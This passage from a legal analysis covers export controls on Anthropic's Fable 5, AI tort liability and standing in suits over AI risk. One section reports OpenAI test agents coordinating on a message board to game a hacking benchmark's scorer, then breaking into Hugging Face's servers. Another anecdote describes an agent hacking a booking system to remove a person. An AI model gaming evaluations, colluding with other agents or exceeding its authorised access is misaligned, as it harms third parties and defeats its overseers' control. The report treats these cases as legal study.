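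A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had provided a better basis by putting the weights of some advanced models on the export-control list, but the Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025. IEEPA would probably not have been a substitute, because it forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

The major questions doctrine might also apply, because the power was new, Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had the model, and Congress was still considering whether to extend the law to remote access. But Commerce's action covered two products and lasted less than three weeks, in an area where Congress has long given presidents wide discretion. After Learning Resources, a challenger would probably do better to argue simply that answering a question is not an "export".

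A licence requirement for exports applies only to exports, so if access is not an export, Anthropic may not have had to disconnect its ordinary users at all. It could have tested this by leaving Fable 5 on. But a wilful violation of the 2018 Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so few companies would risk testing the definition of "export" that way.

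### Getting a judge to decide

Anthropic complied, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable 5, challenged the order by suing in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had gone beyond what the 2018 Act and other laws allow. Legion had lost something concrete, so it had a good argument for standing, the rule on who may sue, which a later section discusses.

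Legion's case ended after the models returned. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case becomes moot when nothing is left to fight over. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over arms-export licences as moot after the State Department agreed to process the applications, without deciding whether the usual law on judicial review of agencies applied. In the Western District of Texas case *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the government stopped regulating exports of files for 3D-printed guns under its arms rules and then asked the judge to dismiss the challenge.

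The government cannot always avoid a ruling by reversing the action being challenged. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), officials had taken a man off the no-fly list, but the Supreme Court let his suit continue because they had not shown that they would never put him back. Legion might have made the same argument, but a small company whose product works again has little reason to pay for years of litigation. The importers in Learning Resources kept litigating for about a year because they were still paying the tariffs and wanted their money back.

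American courts can move quickly in an emergency. In 1971 the government sued to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled 15 days later. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, but Legion did not sue until 11 days in, which left a judge about a week to rule.

Even if the case had continued, a judge might have had little to examine. The Administrative Procedure Act ordinarily lets a court ask whether an agency had evidence, explained its decision and stayed within its powers. The court reviews the record the agency had when it acted, so officials cannot supply better reasons later. But Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from this review. When a Chinese yarn maker challenged its place on a Commerce Department blacklist in Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), the D.C. Circuit held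 that the company had to show an obvious violation of the statute, and the company lost. The exemption may also mean that Loper Bright does not apply to export decisions, because the Court based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act.

Legion's judge might have asked only whether calling access an "export" was obviously wrong, a much easier test for the government to pass than whether it was wrong at all. The judge would have had Lutnick's letter, which gave no reasons, and perhaps some classified evidence.

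Constitutional claims remain possible. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the rule unlawfully restrained speech, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rule, and Bernstein never got a final ruling. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it remains unclear whether model weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

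### Is it a licensing system?

Writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the order, the controls on Anthropic and the staged release of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, though none of them does so alone. In *The Many Open Questions*, a later article in the national security law publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that the administration had still not published the framework it designed under the June order. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a company that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

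A licensing requirement normally combines a duty to get permission with a penalty for going ahead without it. Lutnick's letter imposed both for two named models, so Anthropic was under a licensing requirement in the ordinary sense for 18 days. The letter did not breach the executive order, because Section 3(c) says only that Section 3 does not authorise licensing, and Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Critics see a contradiction with the administration's stated policy, but a court cannot enforce that policy because the order says it creates no enforceable rights.

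GPT-5.6 is a more difficult case. OpenAI waited for approval after a request from officials, and it has not described any penalty for refusing. But it had just seen what happened to a competitor that, by the government's account, refused a request. A business lawyer advising OpenAI on June 26 would have given the competitor's experience far more weight than Section 3(c).

American law has a rule against informal pressure. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a state official may try to persuade companies but may not threaten them to punish or suppress someone's speech. To use the rule against the government here, a plaintiff would have to prove a threat and persuade the court that releasing a model is speech. OpenAI is best placed to know whether anyone threatened it, but it got its general release after 12 days. A customer who waited longer for GPT-5.6 would struggle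 even to show that the government, rather than OpenAI's own caution, caused the delay.

Companies may also be cooperating voluntarily. The James Madison Institute, which favours light regulation, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have given a government testing centre early access to models since 2024, and argues that sharing models a few weeks before release needs no novel legal authority. This is true as long as companies are free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists that freedom as a weakness, because a voluntary system has gaps if major developers stay out.

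Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* offers a less innocent explanation: the leading companies may like the arrangement. They help design the framework and choose the "trusted partners" that get models early, while smaller competitors have to seek favour with officials. The essay also predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis. That may well be right, but the government has not needed to defend such a system.

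### Did the old law work?

The government's response in June offers some reassurance to people who worry about dangerous models. Officials imposed controls three days after Fable 5's release, under a statute that Congress had written partly for technologies it could not yet describe, and lifted them once the company had fixed the reported problem. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and if Amazon's researchers had discovered a reliable way to shut down power stations, hardly anyone would have wanted Lutnick to wait for one. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

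Whether the controls prevented any harm is much less certain. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same thing that evening with an older model. An export control is meant to separate foreign buyers from domestic ones, but this one also cut off American hospitals and banks, along with some of the foreign researchers Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) attributes this to the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy, which leaves officials to choose among overly broad measures.

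Critics object more to how the government used its power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Commerce explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register but negotiated the terms of Anthropic's return in private, leaving the next company without guidance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

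The absence of criteria matters particularly because of the Pentagon dispute. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Without criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it had good reasons to treat Fable 5 differently or was acting on a grudge. If the government had published a threshold, Anthropic could have compared its model with GPT-5.5 and shown a court that the government had applied the threshold unevenly.

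Much of the speed that impressed supporters came from features that worry critics. Commerce could act on a Friday afternoon because it did not have to publish a proposal, give detailed reasons or prepare for ordinary judicial review. Congress had removed those requirements for decisions about what foreigners may buy from the United States, where secrecy is often useful and the people affected are mostly abroad. Commerce stretched the word "export" to cover the use of a chatbot, which also extended the exemption from review to a decision that took an American product away from American customers.

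## Can liability law deal with harm caused by autonomous AI agents?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because of what an attacker might do with it. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation, instead applies after someone has been harmed and determines who pays. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan expects it to be the main law on frontier AI in the United States until legislators pass something stronger. Tort law requires no agency or new statute, and it gives companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

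### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The claimant must prove five things:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened without that carelessness.
4. Foreseeability: the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless.
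5. Damage: the claimant suffered a type of loss that courts compensate.

Strict liability requires no proof of breach. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that can cause serious physical harm no matter how careful people are.

Under product liability law, commercial sellers must pay for injuries caused by defective products. A product can be defective because it was made badly, like a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, because its design is dangerous, or because its warnings are inadequate. Liability for the cracked bottle is strict. For designs, many states use a risk-utility test, which is close to negligence because the claimant usually has to show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost. In other states, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

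### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave the three investigators, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts to read.

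OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on July 21, that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. But five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

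The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its investigators connected it to the break-in the next day. An internal research model did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

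### The negligence claim

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably gives Hugging Face no claim, so suppose it sued OpenAI for negligence in California to recover the cost of the investigation and clean-up.

Parts of a liability case against OpenAI would be easy to make. The company trained the models, chose the test, ran it on its own systems and has published an account of what went wrong. It would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued over the incident, also alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could not blame the agents either, because a recent California statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

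Breach is harder. A common test, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $1 million monitoring system removes a 1% chance of a $500 million break-in, it prevents $5 million in expected harm, so a company that leaves it out is careless.

OpenAI had such a system. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a sensible reason to let the models attempt attacks inside a test, but a weaker reason not to monitor them.

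No court has yet decided how a careful lab runs a hacking test, and the lack of such a standard was one reason Walters's libel claim failed. But following industry custom does not necessarily protect a company from liability. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios. So OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab has identified the same problem, would not be a defence by itself.

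The claimant might also ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, as in the Toyota case. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would extend this inference to any model that does something closely resembling a crime. Without such a rule, Hugging Face would need experts and OpenAI's internal documents, because the outside investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate.

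To prove causation, the claimant has to connect the harm to a particular careless choice. OpenAI's own account offers several:

- Attempts to cheat became more common during a training run, and the training reinforced them.
- Staff gave agents tasks that may have had no solution.
- The company ran the test with reduced safeguards.
- One team noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance.
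- Staff resumed the tests after that incident.

Missing guardrails look like the best candidate, but an alert only helps if somebody acts on it in time. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 and was winding down the next day, so reading an alert on July 13 would have been too late.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. Patricia Zuchowicz received double the maximum dose of a drug because of a naval hospital's mistake, and died of a rare lung disease. Her husband could not rule out that the normal dose would have had the same effect. A federal appeals court upheld an award of damages to him in 1998, reasoning that an overdose is careless because it makes such harm more likely. Hugging Face could make the same argument about switching off safeguards on hacking models.

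The most serious obstacle is that American courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, whether or not AI is involved. Hugging Face mostly lost money and staff time. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's highest court rejected their claims in 2019. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers, but courts disagree about whether harm to data counts as property damage.

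Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". Another arises when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. A person who commits fraud is liable for the lost money, but a developer who carelessly builds a fraudulent agent may not be. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care against creating agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. Judges could adopt this duty without legislation, but they would have to imagine a human's state of mind, which is also a difficulty with SB 53.

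### Would another kind of liability work better?

Product liability would not help Hugging Face, because it covers only products that somebody sold or distributed. The internal model never left OpenAI, and although GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by then, the copies that joined the attack were running in an internal test. If a customer's copy had done the same thing, the claim would be stronger, but an outsider might still lose under a consumer-expectations test. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing lost a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect.

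In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, proposes strict liability for advanced AI, putting it in the same category as blasting. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this if they see AI as socially useful. The traditional rule covers physical harm, so Hugging Face would have trouble with it too.

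Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has made the fullest argument for strict liability. Weil points out that nobody can yet predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour. If no reasonable precaution was available, the developer did not breach its duty of care, and the victim gets nothing under negligence law. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpreventable, an argument that would be difficult to make to a jury.

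Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers might withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for every misuse while part of the benefit went to other people. For example, if a model taught a beginner to program so well that the student later robbed a crypto wallet, a general strict liability rule would make the developer pay. This objection is persuasive for misuse by customers, but weaker for an attack that nobody requested, carried out by agents under the developer's own control.

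Under vicarious liability, employers pay for their employees' wrongs at work, however carefully they chose and trained them. If OpenAI had hired 700 people to take a hacking test and they had broken into another company to pass it, a court might well hold OpenAI liable. The rule doesn't currently cover AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which OpenAI would be liable. Ramakrishnan adds that vicarious liability can depend too much on whether the agent behaved reasonably. If a model relies on a database that its developer carelessly filled with errors, the model may have done nothing unreasonable, but the developer should still pay.

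### When nobody can say who did what

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a more radical objection in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They describe modern AI agents as having "fluid agency": their behaviour is partly random, changes as people interact with them, and adapts to new situations. A user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means and often changes the intermediate goals. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this makes the human and machine contributions impossible to separate, which undermines any law that traces a harmful act back to a person. For tort law, they would replace the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes for particular companies and sectors.

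A court would not need to divide responsibility for the Hugging Face attack among 700 agents, because every agent belonged to OpenAI and no outside user had given any of them instructions. Nobody could sensibly make that division anyway, because the agents' actions were too entangled. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent.

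Tort law has long dealt with harms that have mixed causes. Under vicarious liability, courts don't have to separate the employer's instructions from the employee's bad judgment. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in Charles Summers's direction and one pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose it was, so California's highest court held both men liable unless one could show that the pellet was not his. In 1980 the same court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, although she could not identify which company had made it. Each would pay according to its share of the market. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, compares AI causation problems to those in medical malpractice, where courts regularly have to separate the effects of a doctor's error from those of the illness.

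These precedents resolve much of the objection. The objection applies better to copyright, where ownership can depend on who contributed what, than to negligence, where a careless act need only be one of the causes of the harm.

The claim is stronger when several independent people are involved. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A user who types "book me a class" has probably not been careless, but one who has seen the agent break rules before and adds "do whatever it takes" may have been. Little case law covers the situations in between, and a lost place is worth too little for anyone to bring a lawsuit that would set a precedent. A no-fault scheme would suit many such small harms, as workers' compensation did for factory injuries, if legislators could define the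 accidents it covers.

It is also unclear what someone who modifies a model would be liable for. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and retrain it to remove the safeguards. Someone who does this and releases the result has created a foreseeable danger, so a negligence claim against them seems plausible. It is much less certain whether the original developer should also pay damages. A developer who knew the safeguards would be removed within days seems careless, but liability for every later change could make open release unaffordable.

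If a court found both the developer and the modifier at fault, California law would let the victim collect the whole economic loss from either one. The victim would choose the developer, because the modifier may be a student with no money.

### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to deal with the causation problem. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, a court would have presumed that the breach caused the output, and the company could have tried to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

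The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Under the directive, claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court can also order the company to hand over evidence.

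The directive is clearer than American law about those who modify products. It treats a company as a manufacturer if the company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a hobbyist who uploads a retrained model is probably exempt.

If an AI agent sold by a company deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim for the lost data under the new directive, whereas an American family might struggle to find any claim. But Hugging Face would do no better under the directive than in California, because only individuals can claim, the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and nobody had placed the attacking model on the market.

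The withdrawn proposal would have been more useful to Hugging Face, since it covered companies and dealt with fault. Without it, the claim depends on each country's ordinary law. German courts, like American ones, are reluctant to award compensation for purely economic loss caused by carelessness, while French law has no general rule against awarding it.

### What a company cannot pay

So far the losses have been small enough for OpenAI to pay. Suppose instead that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $20 billion on removing the risk, even though that would spare society an expected loss of $100 billion.

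Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this better than strict liability, because a company that takes enough care can escape liability altogether. One of Ramakrishnan's examples has a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer chooses among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability |
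|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it has the lowest total of safety costs and expected harm, at $400 million. Under strict liability, the developer prefers the basic programme because it would pay a total of $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

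If courts use negligence and treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million and owe nothing further, so it upgrades. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, so the developer goes back to the basic programme and risks lawsuits at an expected cost of $60 million. Negligence therefore helps up to a point, but no liability rule can make a purely self-interested company spend more than it expects to save.

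Real companies also care about their reputation, and their staff do not want to cause a disaster. But the threat of damages is weakest for disasters large enough to bankrupt the company, which are the ones that most need preventing.

### Three repairs

Compulsory insurance would fix the incentive if anyone could provide it. A fair premium would equal the expected harm, which is $100 billion for a 1% risk of $10 trillion in damage, and an insurer would presumably charge less for better safeguards. But no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, and the world's reinsurers, who insure the insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital between them. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors, where the victims and losses are easy to identify. For catastrophes, Tran expects that governments will have to back private insurers,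 which raises the question of why taxpayers should insure AI companies.

Weil's best-known proposal is to use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, when a small accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one. The aim is to charge the company while it can still pay. Suppose a certain failure causes 1,000 accidents costing $10 million each for every $10 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion would leave $9 trillion of the catastrophe unpaid, so courts would add $9 billion in punitive damages to each small accident. A company running a 1% risk of catastrophe can expect about ten small accidents, and therefore about $90 billion in punitive damages. Together with the $10 billion it already expected to lose from a 1% chance of forfeiting its $1 trillion, this roughly equals the catastrophe's expected harm of $100 billion.

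The arithmetic works, but the award faces two legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. This award is 900 times the compensation. Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 case in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions.

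The figure of 1,000 would be even harder to derive. The Hugging Face attack could be evidence that hundreds of agents will cooperate in a crime, or that agents being tested will cheat clumsily and, as Greenblatt found, only rarely try to deceive humans. Two honest experts' estimates of how close the attack came to a catastrophe could differ by a factor of a thousand, and the award would change by the same factor.

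Punitive damages for near misses might also discourage companies from disclosing them. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a company facing a $9 billion award might have kept quiet. Ramakrishnan sees this as a weakness of all tort liability, because claimants can use every safety test and internal warning as evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts must check the labs in advance. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they also worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

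The last proposal is modeled on insurance for nuclear accidents. Under a 1957 American law, each reactor operator buys a fixed amount of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators aren't liable for anything beyond it. That would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so an AI fund would have to be far larger.

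Suppose that ten AI companies, each worth $1 trillion, pledged everything they had to a shared compensation fund. The fund could then pay for $10 trillion in harm. A company running a 1% risk of causing that much harm would still expect to lose only $10 billion, but the other nine would expect to lose $90 billion between them, which gives them a strong reason to supervise it. Nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants.

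AI companies would be harder to organise than nuclear operators. Reactors are few and licensed, whereas open AI models can be downloaded and retrained, so a fund for AI would have to decide whether to include the people who retrain them, as well as foreign labs. Competing companies would also have to show each other their most valuable secrets. Tran doubts that countries competing over AI would agree on an international fund.

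## Can a court act on a risk that falls on everyone?

Damages, insurance and compensation funds all pay people after a disaster. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, wanted a court to act before one happened. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt describes spending two years trying to persuade the state's legislators to create an office of AI safety, but the bills died soon after they were introduced. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself.

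### Hunt's case

Hunt wanted an order barring OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. He made five claims under state law:

- OpenAI had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety.
- It had violated the public trust doctrine, a duty in Hawaii's constitution to protect natural resources.
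- Its products had a defective design.
- It had failed to warn people of the dangers.
- It had designed the products negligently.

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit because Hunt lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", words from which the Supreme Court has derived three requirements for standing. The plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, the defendant must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it.

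The judge found no such injury. Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs in Hawaii and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, but a 2013 precedent requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". The harms were also too general to be concrete, and Hunt had not shown that they would affect him differently from other residents. He pointed to his expertise in AI safety, which he said would be enough in Hawaii's own courts. The judge replied that federal courts are stricter and that expertise is not a personal stake.

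An order against OpenAI would not have solved the problem either, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market and cited Massachusetts v. EPA, a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gas emissions, although it was unclear how much regulation would slow global warming. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had authorised such challenges to the EPA, and plaintiffs with such a right need not meet all the normal standards for immediacy and remedy. Congress could presumably do the same for AI by letting people challenge an agency's failure to inspect a model, but plaintiffs would still need a concrete interest of their own.

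The judge also quoted Cousart v. OpenAI, a 2024 decision in which a California federal court dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. That court accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

OpenAI also argued that regulating AI is a political question. Under the political question doctrine, federal courts refuse to decide disputes that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that no legal standard can resolve. The judge did not decide whether the doctrine applied to AI, because the lack of standing was enough to end the case.

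Hunt could amend four of the five claims, but not the public trust claim, because the public trust duty binds the state and OpenAI is a private company. Hunt then filed an amended complaint with a new request for an order against the use of AI in Hawaii, and on October 9 a judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

### Why a shared risk is hard to sue over

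People can sue over an injury even when many others share it. If a factory poisons a town's water, everyone who falls ill can sue. In FEC v. Akins (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying organisation, even though every other voter lacked it too, because each of them was missing something definite. But the more people share a risk that has not yet hurt anybody, the harder it is for any one of them to sue over it in federal court, because nobody can point to an injury that is personal and imminent.

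An organisation can sometimes add up its members' risks to show that it is entitled to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit heard an environmental group's challenge to a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule exposed each person to roughly a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop the disease, and the court found that sufficient for the group to sue. Three years later, in a case about forests, the Supreme Court refused to rely on the statistical likelihood that some member of a group would suffer harm, so it is doubtful how far organisations can still use this method.

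Adding up members' risks would do little to establish standing over an AI catastrophe in any case. If 500,000 members each run an independent 1 in 200,000 risk of cancer, the expected number of cases is 2.5, and there is about a 92% chance that at least one member gets cancer. If there is instead a 1 in 200,000 chance of a disaster that kills everybody, the expected number of deaths among the members is also 2.5, but the chance that any of them dies in it is only 1 in 200,000. Federal standing is therefore easier to establish for a risk that will very likely harm at least one member than for one that may kill everyone.

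Some people who run AI companies give far higher odds. Boston 25 News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of injury instead of a certain one, and 25% would surely be substantial. But Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, not based on anything like the medical data on skin cancer, so a judge might give it little weight.

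Governments also need standing in federal court. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) describes a case in which the United States tried to stop Hawaii from suing energy companies. The judge ruled that the federal government lacked standing because the alleged harm to national energy policy and commerce was too abstract.

### The state-court route

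State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

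The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers as well as competitors by forbidding any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. "Unfair" can also cover conduct that breaks no specific law but conflicts with a policy the legislature has adopted. The nonprofits cite California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A judge can issue an injunction before any harm occurs, because the law also applies to a company that only "proposes to engage" in unfair competition.

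English courts used public nuisance law centuries ago against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. California's version covers harm to health, comfort or the use of property that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Widespread harm helps make a public official's claim possible, although it was one obstacle in Hunt's case.

A private person who sues over a public nuisance has to show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. If someone digs a trench across a road, people forced to detour cannot sue, but a rider who falls in and breaks a leg can. The nonprofits would probably struggle to meet this requirement. They may avoid it by using nuisance only as one of the policies behind their unfair competition claim.

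The Unfair Competition Law has its own standing rule. Until 2004 anybody could sue on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses such as garages and nail salons. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over.

The four groups say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. California's highest court accepted a loss like this in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna discouraging them from referring patients outside its network. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding, and the court held that this time could count as lost money or property. The resources had to be spent responding to a threat to the association's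 existing mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit did not count.

A year later, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged rules that made the abortion pill mifepristone easier to get. The groups claimed standing partly because they had spent money on studies and on informing the public. The Court held unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning. It distinguished a 1982 case in which a landlord's lies about vacant flats had directly interfered with a housing group's counselling service.

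California's rule probably helps some of the four nonprofits more than others. Heat Initiative works on children's safety online, so it may be able to show that it moved staff from other projects to deal with chatbots. The Alliance for Secure AI was presumably going to spend its money on AI anyway, so it would have to show which work it gave up. One plaintiff with standing would probably be enough to keep the case going.

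### When the state sues

An attorney general can bring such a case more easily, because state law allows the office to sue for the public without any injury of its own. In its June 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office needed only a short paragraph to explain its authority to sue, citing its power to enforce consumer law "in the public interest".

OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. Among other things, the state wants to ban offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

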